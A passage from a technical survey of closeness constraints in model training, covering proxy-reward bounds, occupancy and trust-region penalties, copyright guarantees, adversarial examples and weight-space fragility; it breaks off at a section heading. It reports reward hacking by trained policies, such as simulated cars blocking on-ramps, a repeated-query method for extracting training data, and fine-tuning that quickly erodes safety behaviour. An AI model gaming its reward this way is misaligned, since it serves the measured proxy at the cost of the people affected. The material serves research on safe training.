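Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to prove when a gain in measured reward implies a gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards on the reference policy's own behaviour. Let M and G be the changes in average measured and true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

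G ≥ (M − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The proof splits measured reward into a part that follows true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift in the remainder's average to at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any measured gain beyond that must reflect a gain in true reward.

If r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the remainder can account for up to 0.6 of a measured gain. A measured gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a measured gain of 0.5 allows a true loss of up to 0.125. A reward model whose mean squared error is 20% of the true reward's variance has a correlation of at least 0.8, but checking this requires a sample scored by the true standard. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some settings the guarantee can never exceed zero, even though some policy improves both rewards.

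The bound requires both rewards to have a finite standard deviation, which the 1/t² example lacks. If the tail shrinks as 1/t³ instead, the standard deviation is 0.87, and a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the mean reward by at most 0.87. A KL limit would still allow an unlimited rise, because this tail is also heavy.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) separately proposes chi-squared divergence for training directly on human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical, while they also test penalties in simulated environments.

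### Penalties on visited states

An agent's actions change which states it meets next. An action penalty compares the choices that two policies make in the same state. An occupancy penalty compares how often they visit each state, usually together with the action they take there. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with an insulin controller whose measured reward favors saving money on insulin, while its true reward reflects the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stays close to it in actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

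In a simplified example, the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving a good state for a permanently bad one, and training raises this to 0.2%. The KL divergence between the action probabilities in the good state is about 0.0004 nats per step, but training raises the chance of being in the bad state after 1,000 steps from 63% to 86%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalties on the average action divergence per step cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result covers KL, chi-squared and a wide family of related measures.

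Much of the problem comes from averaging over steps, as with per-token KL. The divergence in this case totals about 0.17 nats over the 1,000 steps, and the single-event ceiling does apply to that total. A tight enough limit on the total would therefore prevent the change, but it could also rule out most useful learning in a long task.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulations and in chatbot training. In the traffic simulation, the measured reward was based on average speed, and the true reward was based on everyone's commute time. Without a penalty, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

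| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
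| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed training without one. For insulin, nearly all the further improvement came from switching to occupancy, and chi-squared added little. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task. In the chatbot task it did better by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation between runs under KL (0.27). The "true" reward in that task also came from a larger reward model rather than human judgement.

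The researchers chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have. They also had to estimate occupancy divergence with a second network, so the theorem's guarantee does not hold exactly for the trained policies.

For a chatbot that writes a single response, action and occupancy penalties coincide, because the text so far records every action taken. They can differ once an agent uses tools or talks with a user over several turns. Switching to an occupancy penalty does not by itself solve the heavy-tail problem, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy.

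### Near access-freeness

Copyright offers a case where closeness is supposed to prevent one specific, meaningful event. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a "safe" model trained without access to a given protected work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt x and every output y that p can produce,

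log₂(p(y given x) / safe_C(y given x)) ≤ k

This is a ratio cap of 2ᵏ, with a separate reference model for each work if necessary. It follows that

p(output resembles C) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(output resembles C)

The bound holds for any definition of resemblance, including close paraphrase. Its strength depends on the reference model. A model that never saw a long passage should have a tiny chance of reproducing it, perhaps 2⁻³⁰⁰, so even a cap of 2²⁰ leaves copying practically impossible. Vyas and colleagues also give a version for KL divergence, but it needs the log-ratio to stay close to its average, and the bound must add a separate term for outputs where it doesn't.

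They build such a model by splitting the training data so that each work appears in only one half, then training a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to one. In their example, each model recites its own memorised work half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model never recites either work. The cap, 2ᵏ, is at most 1/(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so the cap is low only if they largely agree. A second method trains a model on all the data and rejects any output to which it gives a much higher probability than the safe models do. If this filter rejects half the outputs, the cap doubles and the distribution of outputs can change by up to 50% in total variation.

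*Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies the idea during generation. It combines a safe model, trained on permissively licensed text, with a stronger model that may have memorised protected works, and limits the total divergence from the safe model. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) shows that ln(1/q) nats, the threshold at which a KL limit stops ruling out an event, applies to copying a work even under a ratio cap. A per-token budget adds up to a larger total as the output gets longer, and at the setting its developers used, it was too large to protect any of the passages tested. Choosing among complete outputs of the safe model avoids this growth, for the same reason that best-of-n can make no outcome more than n times as likely, but the stronger model then contributes nothing.

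*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still copy, using two constructions that exploit different weaknesses. In one, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, the training method stores a table that links the ideas of each work, which copyright does not protect, to its full text. Given a prompt that states those ideas, the model trained on the half of the data containing the work outputs it with certainty, while the other model gives it only a tiny probability. The work is then the only output to which both models give a nonzero probability. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales the results, so it outputs the work every time. It still satisfies the definition, but k is so large on that prompt that the bound does not limit copying.

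Cohen's second construction works even when k is fixed and very small. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. With k = 0.1, the trained model can give the correct next bit of its training data 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. A user can ask the same question several thousand times and take the majority answer to recover the bit. Repeating this for each bit reproduces the entire dataset, even though each individual answer is almost random.

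Both models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still protect people in many natural settings. Vyas and colleagues had already considered the case where a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for it back. The safe model would output the text too, and they consider that acceptable. Cohen's examples are harder to dismiss because the users know none of the protected wording. Cohen also reviews other critics, who object that removing every duplicate of a work from the training data is infeasible. If copies remain in both halves of the data, the supposedly safe models may reproduce the work too.

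Cohen proposes a guarantee about users instead. A user who would copy a work with probability at most β when using a model not trained on it should copy it with probability at most κ when using the real model. Differentially private training can provide this guarantee by adding randomness, so that changing one training item makes no resulting model more than about e^ε times as likely. This is also a ratio cap, but it applies to the trained model itself and therefore covers any number of prompts.

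The proof requires that no protected expression appear in more than one training item. The copying risk is then roughly e^ε · β · N, where N is the number of protected works the data gives access to. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion.

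## Trust regions and the build-up of small updates

The guarantees described so far depend on a model's distance from a fixed reference. A trust region limits only the distance from the model's previous version, so a long series of small permitted updates can move the model far from where it started.

### What a trust region protects

In reinforcement learning, the learner improves the current policy using data collected by that policy. But a policy that acts differently reaches different states, so estimates based on the old policy's data become less reliable as the policy changes. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

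Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the resulting error:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old ‖ new), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

- η(new) is the average total reward that the new policy would really earn, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step.
- L(new) is the estimate of that reward from the old data. It adds up the advantages of the new policy's actions, but weights each state by how often the old policy visited it. An action's advantage is the extra reward it brings compared with the old policy's average in that state.
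- max KL(old ‖ new) is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any single state.
- ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative.

If the right-hand side exceeds the old policy's reward, the update must have raised the reward. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update therefore never lowers the reward.

The bound contains only rewards and probabilities, so it limits error in the estimated reward but not changes in the meaning of what the model writes. If the reward favours telling patients to take their tablets without food, the theorem guarantees steady progress towards that advice. In the OpenAI accident, where a bug reversed the reward, a perfect trust region would only have made the model's outputs worsen more smoothly.

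The KL divergence here also runs in the opposite direction to the usual RLHF penalty, so it restricts new behaviour less. A limit of 0.01 nats on KL(old ‖ new) lets the probability of an event increase from one in a million to about 1% in one update. The same increase gives a KL(new ‖ old), the direction used in RLHF, of 0.082 nats.

The guarantee is too strict to use directly. If γ is 0.99 and the largest advantage is 1, C is 39,600, so an update with an estimated gain of 1 is guaranteed to improve the policy only if the KL divergence stays below 0.000025 nats in every state. Schulman and colleagues note that such a large coefficient would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead applies a hand-chosen KL limit to the average over visited states, because checking every state is impractical. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that a limit on the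 average still bounds how much reward can be lost, but this bound, like the original guarantee, covers only a single update.

### How PPO clips updates

TRPO is costly to compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its KL limit with a simpler rule. Each round of PPO has four steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the software records the probability of each action taken.
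2. The learner estimates each action's advantage, A.
3. The learner makes several passes through the data. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio r of the new probability to the old one, and it adjusts the policy to increase the average of min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A). The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range.
4. The new policy becomes the old policy, and the next round begins.

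Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage. Raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.6. With a negative advantage, the objective increases as the probability falls, but only down to 0.4. Taking the minimum matters when a ratio has moved the wrong way. If a bad action has become more likely, for example, reducing its probability still increases the objective, however large the ratio.

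Clipping helps training. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best KL penalty and −0.39 with neither.

But clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further. It does not pull the ratio back or stop it from moving for other reasons. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each round, so the first adjustment is not clipped, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. After that, adjustments made for one action can change the probabilities of others, because all actions share the same network weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that this can push a ratio that is already out of range further out. The condition for it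 held in 25% to 45% of the samples they checked, depending on the task.

Even if every sampled ratio stayed in range, the divergence could be large. Suppose the old model answers "with food" 50% of the time, "after breakfast" 49% and "on an empty stomach" 1%, and the only sampled answer is "with food". The new model swaps the probabilities of the other two answers. The sampled answer's ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence is 1.9 nats and the model now gives the wrong advice almost half the time. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more possible actions, the divergence has no upper limit when only one sampled ratio is bounded. More samples from the same state would reveal the swap, but a language model rarely revisits the same long text.

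In early tests on simulated robots, PPO left its nominal trust region. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence stayed low with well-tuned settings. Wang and colleagues measured maximum ratios above 4 on every task, against a limit of 1.2. On three tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were out of range.

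Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to implementation details such as reward scaling, but Wang and colleagues found that clipping was still essential. Training failed on all their robotics tasks when they removed clipping or widened its range to 0.4–1.6. In their tests, a penalty that took effect when the KL divergence left the trust region raised average reward by 15% on one task and 25% on another. The two groups' findings are compatible because clipping can restrain a policy enough to help training without enforcing its stated limit.

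### How small updates add up

Each PPO round ends by making the updated policy the new starting point, and the next round measures change from there. Even if every update stayed within its limit, the total change could grow much faster than the sum of the individual updates.

The simplest case is a policy that draws a number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If two such policies have means a distance d apart, the KL divergence between them is d²/2. An update of 0.01 nats therefore moves the mean by √0.02, or about 0.141. After 1,000 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 141.4, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

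141.4² / 2 ≈ 10,000 nats

The divergences of the individual updates add up to only 10 nats. In general, n equal updates in one direction produce n² times the divergence of a single update, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. If each update went left or right at random, the expected total would be 10 nats, and updates that cancelled out exactly would leave no divergence. A reward that keeps favouring the same change produces updates closer to the one-direction case, at least until the policy has little left to gain.

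A language model can change substantially in far fewer updates. If each update raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event as far as possible while keeping KL(old ‖ new) at 0.01 nats, the first update takes it to 1%, the second to 3% and the third to 6%. After 21 updates, the probability is above 99%. The KL divergences of the individual updates sum to 0.21 nats, but the KL divergence of the final model from the original is more than 13 nats. As with heavy-tailed rewards, the limit permits this drift, but the example doesn't show that training usually produces it.

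Stricter measures of distance accumulate too. A rule that kept every probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would let a one-in-a-million event reach 50% after 72 updates, because the ratios multiply. Adding the total variation distances of successive updates gives an upper bound on the total change. But by Pinsker's inequality, an update of 0.01 nats may have a total variation distance as large as 0.07, so after 15 updates the bound can exceed 1, which is already the largest possible distance.

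### Limits over long responses

In language models, changes also build up within each response, because a change to an early token alters the text on which every later token depends. The model that writes the responses (the sampling model) often differs slightly from the model in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list three causes: the two models run on different software, small rounding differences can activate different parts of some networks, and the sampling model may be several updates behind.

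The theory of trust regions carries over, with the sampling model as the old policy. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the 2015 result. But Li and colleagues show that the classical bound is useless at modern lengths. For a response of T tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most δ at any token, the error in the estimated improvement can be as large as

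T(T − 1) · δ

With 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001 nats, the bound is 1,677. The paper derives several tighter bounds, the best of which is 4.1 if the divergence over the whole response is also small, but this is still larger than any possible reward. One of the bounds grows as (4/3) · T^(3/2) · δ, and δ would have to be under 0.000003 nats to bring it below 1 at this length.

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the average over the response. Discarding only that token would not restore the guarantee, because it changes what the model learns from but not how far apart the two models are. The guarantee requires the limit to hold for every text the model could produce, but the mask checks only the sampled responses. They acknowledge this and suggest using the share of accepted responses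 to test whether the condition holds.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. PPO clipping made training less stable, while TRM kept it stable with either a limit of 0.05 nats at any token or a limit of 0.001 nats on the average. When they doubled both limits, neither kept training stable on its own, but the two together did. The 0.05 limit is more than 10,000 times what the bound above would require, so the experiment supports using TRM to stabilise training but doesn't test the guarantee.

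Other researchers still made decisions token by token but replaced the ratio. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPPO, which estimates the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The ratio is a poor substitute for that divergence. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10 even though almost no probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio of 0.81 is within PPO's range, even though the chance of choosing a different token has risen from 1% to 20%. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes ratio limits as too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones.

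DPPO still allows the same divergence at every token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes CPPO, which adds two rules. The first sets a tighter limit for early tokens, since they influence more of the response. In most of the experiments, this limit starts at a total variation distance of 0.15 and relaxes to about 0.19 by the end of the response. The second keeps a running average of the divergence and lowers the next token's limit once that average exceeds a budget.

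Mao and colleagues compared the methods on three years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best point in training. The baseline, GRPO, uses PPO-style clipping and scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

| Method | What it limits | Over what length | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
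| GRPO | Ratio for the sampled token | One token | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| DPPO | Divergence of next-token probabilities | One token | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| TRM, maximum | Largest KL at any token | Whole response | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| TRM, average | Average KL per token | Whole response | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | Divergence at each token and its running average | Every opening stretch of the response | 31.11 | 54.79 |

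The comparison between DPPO and CPPO is the most informative, because both use the same divergence estimate and the same basic threshold. CPPO scored 1.9 to 5.6 points higher on all four models tested, so controlling where the divergence falls seems to help. But its theoretical bound is still too loose to guarantee anything. At the settings used for one of the smaller models, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, the bound allows an error of about 360,000. A uniform limit would allow eight times more. The scores measure only success at mathematics, so they provide no evidence about semantic drift.

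All these masks allow some outward movement. A mask normally drops an update only when the token is outside the trust region and the update seems likely to move it further out. DPPO estimates the direction from the sampled token alone. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts whether the divergence over the whole vocabulary will rise.

In 61 trials, an average of 1,435 tokens per trial were outside the trust region, and the two rules disagreed on about 82 of them. Of the disputed updates that the old rule kept, 36.9% were followed by an increase in divergence, compared with 34.2% of those that the new rule kept. The change in divergence can't be predicted perfectly for each token, because each change to the weights combines the effects of every token in the batch.

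### Current practice

By 2026 many developers had stopped penalising distance from a fixed reference. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning. GLM-5's developers removed it for that reason, and the training recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert attributes the change to automatic checks of the answer being much harder to over-optimise than reward models.

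A small KL penalty still made training collapses less severe in TMax, a recipe Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. But the penalty also lowered the reward, so the final version leaves it out. Instability grew when tasks ran past 10 turns and was absent below five.

Developers of such agents now worry more about drift from the sampling model than about drift from the starting model. DPPO limits drift from the sampling model, and the GLM and Kimi recipes also mask updates when the model in training and the sampling model differ too much. But the sampling model is a recent copy of the model in training, so limiting the distance between them does not limit the distance from the starting model. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty, but this is not guaranteed.

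### Resetting the reference

A developer can also keep the KL penalty but replace the reference from time to time with the current model. Each reset weakens the penalty on the total change, and the effect has a simple formula if training reaches the best policy at each stage. The best policy under a KL penalty is, as before, proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference and the reward stays the same, the next stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After m stages the result is proportional to

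ρ · exp(m · r/β)

which is also the best policy for a single stage with a penalty of β/m. Ten stages at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much change as one stage at β = 0.01, and with enough resets the penalty on total change approaches zero.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a wrong answer, which the original model gives once in a million times, earns 0.3 more reward than any other answer. Each stage multiplies the odds of that answer by e³, or about 20. With a fixed reference, the best policy gives the wrong answer 0.002% of the time, however long training lasts. If the reference is reset four times, making five stages, the final best policy gives it 77% of the time. The KL divergence from the latest reference never exceeds 1 nat at any stage, but the divergence from the original model reaches 10 nats.

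Real training may stop short of the best policy at each stage, which would slow the build-up without capping it. A hard KL budget also fails to cap the build-up if it restarts at each reset. To limit total change, a developer has to keep a frozen copy of the original model and measure against it throughout, but measuring alone does not limit the change. Lambert shows a run that trained the open model OLMo-2-7B with β set to zero. The software recorded the divergence from the reference during the whole run, but nothing in the training objective limited it.

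## High-dimensional geometry and adversarial examples

KL divergence and related, stricter measures compare probabilities. Other closeness constraints limit the length of a vector, such as the changes to an image's pixels or to a model's weights. When the vector has many entries, its length is a poor guide to its effect. Most short changes do almost nothing, but a few of the same length can reverse a model's output. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong even though people still see the same thing.

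### The linear argument

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the problem to the way many small changes to an input add up. For example, a model might score an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 such values. Suppose they range from 0 to 1, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and no value may change by more than 8/255 (about 0.03), a common limit in tests of image models.

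An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way:

150,528 × 8/255 × 0.01 ≈ 47

If coin flips decide the signs instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 8/255 × 0.01 ≈ 0.12

The two altered images are equally far from the original under every Lp norm, but the first changes the score 388 times as much. That factor is √n, where n is the number of values in the image, so it grows with image size. For comparison, if pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would differ by only about 1 between images.

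Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close enough to linear over short distances. They tested this with an attack that takes a single step. It computes how the network's loss (its training error) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

change = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

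On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25. A linear model's error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. Training that network on images with random changes of up to the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate of a similar network to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that resist such attacks. The linear argument therefore explains why the attacks are easy but doesn't prove they must succeed.

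### Concentration on a sphere

A separate geometric argument applies to classifiers of any design. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If the sphere is cut in half along any equator, almost every point lies very close to the cut.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give the standard formula. The share of the sphere that lies farther than ε from a given half, measured along the surface, is at most

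√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.4%. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the true share is 45%.

The bound holds for any region that covers half the sphere, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary, because a hemisphere has the fewest points within ε of it of all such regions. This result is called an isoperimetric inequality.

Even a region much smaller than half the sphere lies near most points. Suppose a classifier makes a few errors and we want them as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement packs them into a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface extends to within 2.33/√n of the equator, where most points are. In a paper first known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, use this to limit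 the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In 500 dimensions the limit is approximately

- 0.10 for an error rate of 1%
- 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million
- 0.27 for an error rate of one in a billion

Making errors ten million times rarer does not even triple the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers still found errors by searching along the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

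The theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors. With unlimited training data, a simpler network learned a perfect boundary between the spheres and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for this task.

### Whether the failure is inevitable

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that holds even for a classifier with no errors on the original data. They measure the distance to the whole region that the classifier assigns to other classes. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. A random member of that class is either already misclassified or within ε of another class's region, with a probability of at least

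1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V is the class's highest density divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the sphere. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 99.6% when V is 1 and 58% when V is 100, and there is no guarantee once V reaches 236. A class that occupies a thousandth of the sphere has a V of at least 1,000, so the formula gives no guarantee for it at these settings.

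The same researchers prove a similar bound for images, which they treat as points in a cube because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. This bound also weakens as the class becomes denser. Under the L-infinity limit of 8/255 from the linear example, their main formula gives no guarantee, even for a class spread evenly over the cube.

They also show that the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. An attack that can fool every possible classifier then needs exactly twice the L2 change, but the image's L2 length also doubles, so the relative change needed stays the same. In their experiments, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136. They attribute the difference largely to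 the photographs' greater variety and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

The main reply to the inevitability theorems is that natural data do not fill the space evenly. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a useful robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a tiny fraction of the space. It also proves that this concentration is sufficient if the classes are far enough apart, because a classifier can then assign a class's label to every point within ε of that class's region. As evidence that natural images meet this condition, the paper cites human vision. The inevitability theorems cover every classifier, including human vision, yet people still recognise the altered images.

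This comparison favours people somewhat, because attackers choose the changes using a network's gradients and can't do the same with a brain. Optical illusions show that human vision has weaknesses too. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, answers that illusions take skill and effort to design, while one gradient step is often enough to fool a network.

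In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of the problem the geometry of real images could explain. They looked for a set of CIFAR-10 images about as large as the set a robustly trained classifier gets wrong, but with as few other images near it as possible. The best set they found held 14% of the images, and 29% lay in it or within 8/255 of it. The classifier got 13% of images wrong, and attacks within the same limit succeeded on 53%. Geometry therefore makes a success rate of at most about 29% unavoidable, and the remaining 24 percentage points need another explanation. On MNIST the gap was much smaller (8% from geometry against 11% for attacks). The calculation shows only that errors could be arranged this way, and training might never find such a classifier.

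### Explanations since 2025

Researchers still disagree about what fills that gap. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and counted the dimensions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the count was about 3,060 of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Nearly every image is therefore close to the "cat" region. Across 18 networks, more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, but even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions.

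The correlation fits the proposed explanation, but the method may exaggerate the correlation. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the resulting images will be almost as varied as the noise. The dimension count therefore partly measures how close the noise is to the cat class, which is what it is meant to explain.

A second account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can change many unrelated features slightly so that the overlaps add up on the target. This applies the linear argument inside the network. In small artificial networks, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025)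 found that gradient attacks matched those predicted from the overlaps with a cosine similarity above 0.92. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for the attack doesn't by itself establish superposition as the source.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds that adversarial training makes networks drop features, especially those that overlap most with others, but treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested the geometric account directly and found that the number of dimensions has an effect. However, key assumptions of the theorems fail in practice, so geometry alone may not be enough to explain adversarial examples. The evidence favours a combined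 explanation in which many dimensions allow small changes to add up, and what a network has learned determines whether they do.

### From altered inputs to altered models

All these results concern a fixed model and inputs that are close together, whereas fine-tuning changes the model. The difference between chosen and random directions also applies to weights, because weights and pixels play the same role in the sum that produces a linear score. For small weight changes of equal L2 length, the most effective direction moves an output about √n times as far as a typical random direction, where n is the number of weights. With 7 billion weights, the factor is about 84,000. A limit on weight distance that is safe for random changes may therefore be far too loose for chosen ones.

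*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared random and worst-direction changes to the weights of three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. Random changes up to a certain size left the models' scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety unchanged, although the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct. Changes in the worst direction destroyed all four abilities at the smallest step tested.

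Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The researchers took the direction in which fine-tuning had moved one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, and moved the weights along it over the same range of distances. When the training data resembled the original data, this was about as harmless as moving in a random direction. Abilities declined sooner when the training data was a general set of instructions that differed more from the original data. After ten training steps on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly along the resulting direction while the other scores held up. A developer who checked only weight distance and general ability would have missed the change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reviews similar findings and notes that mixing safe examples with the harmful ones can keep a model in the stable region.

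*Neural Thickets* (2026) found that even a small random change to a large pretrained model's weights often improves performance on some tasks and degrades it on others. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded those gains on most reasoning tasks by adding random amounts to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. Their analysis suggests that small weight changes act mainly by shifting those scores, which is a reason to measure a model's outputs rather than how far its weights have moved.

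Training can also introduce rare errors while average performance improves. Gilmer and colleagues started a network at a perfect solution to the two-sphere task and kept training it. Its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps a search could find adversarial examples.

The inevitability theorems do not carry over to weights, because they assume points with a limited density on a sphere or in a cube, and trained weights are not random draws from such a space. Ordinary training also updates weights to reduce its own loss rather than to cause the most damage, so the damage depends on how much the direction of the update overlaps with a harmful one.

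These results also don't weaken the proofs about KL divergence. If a small change to the weights destroys an ability, the output probabilities change greatly on the affected prompts, so the KL divergence on those prompts is large. As before, the gap is in the prompts nobody measured, which may be close to the measured ones. The geometric argument applies to any region, including the set of prompts on which the old and new models disagree. If prompts were spread evenly over a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and the models disagreed on one in a million, the average prompt would be within about 0.15 of a disagreement. This is only an illustration, because real prompts are strings of tokens and are far from evenly spread.

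## Distances between hidden representations

A language model turns a prompt into next-token probabilities by computing a series of activation vectors, called its hidden representations. Some closeness constraints apply to these vectors, such as Mukhoti and colleagues' feature-distance penalty. Adding such a constraint restricts a model more than a KL limit on outputs alone only if models with close outputs can have different representations, and the constraint protects behaviour only if models with close representations also have close outputs. In general, neither kind of closeness guarantees the other, but researchers have proved each implication under certain conditions.

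### Close outputs with different representations

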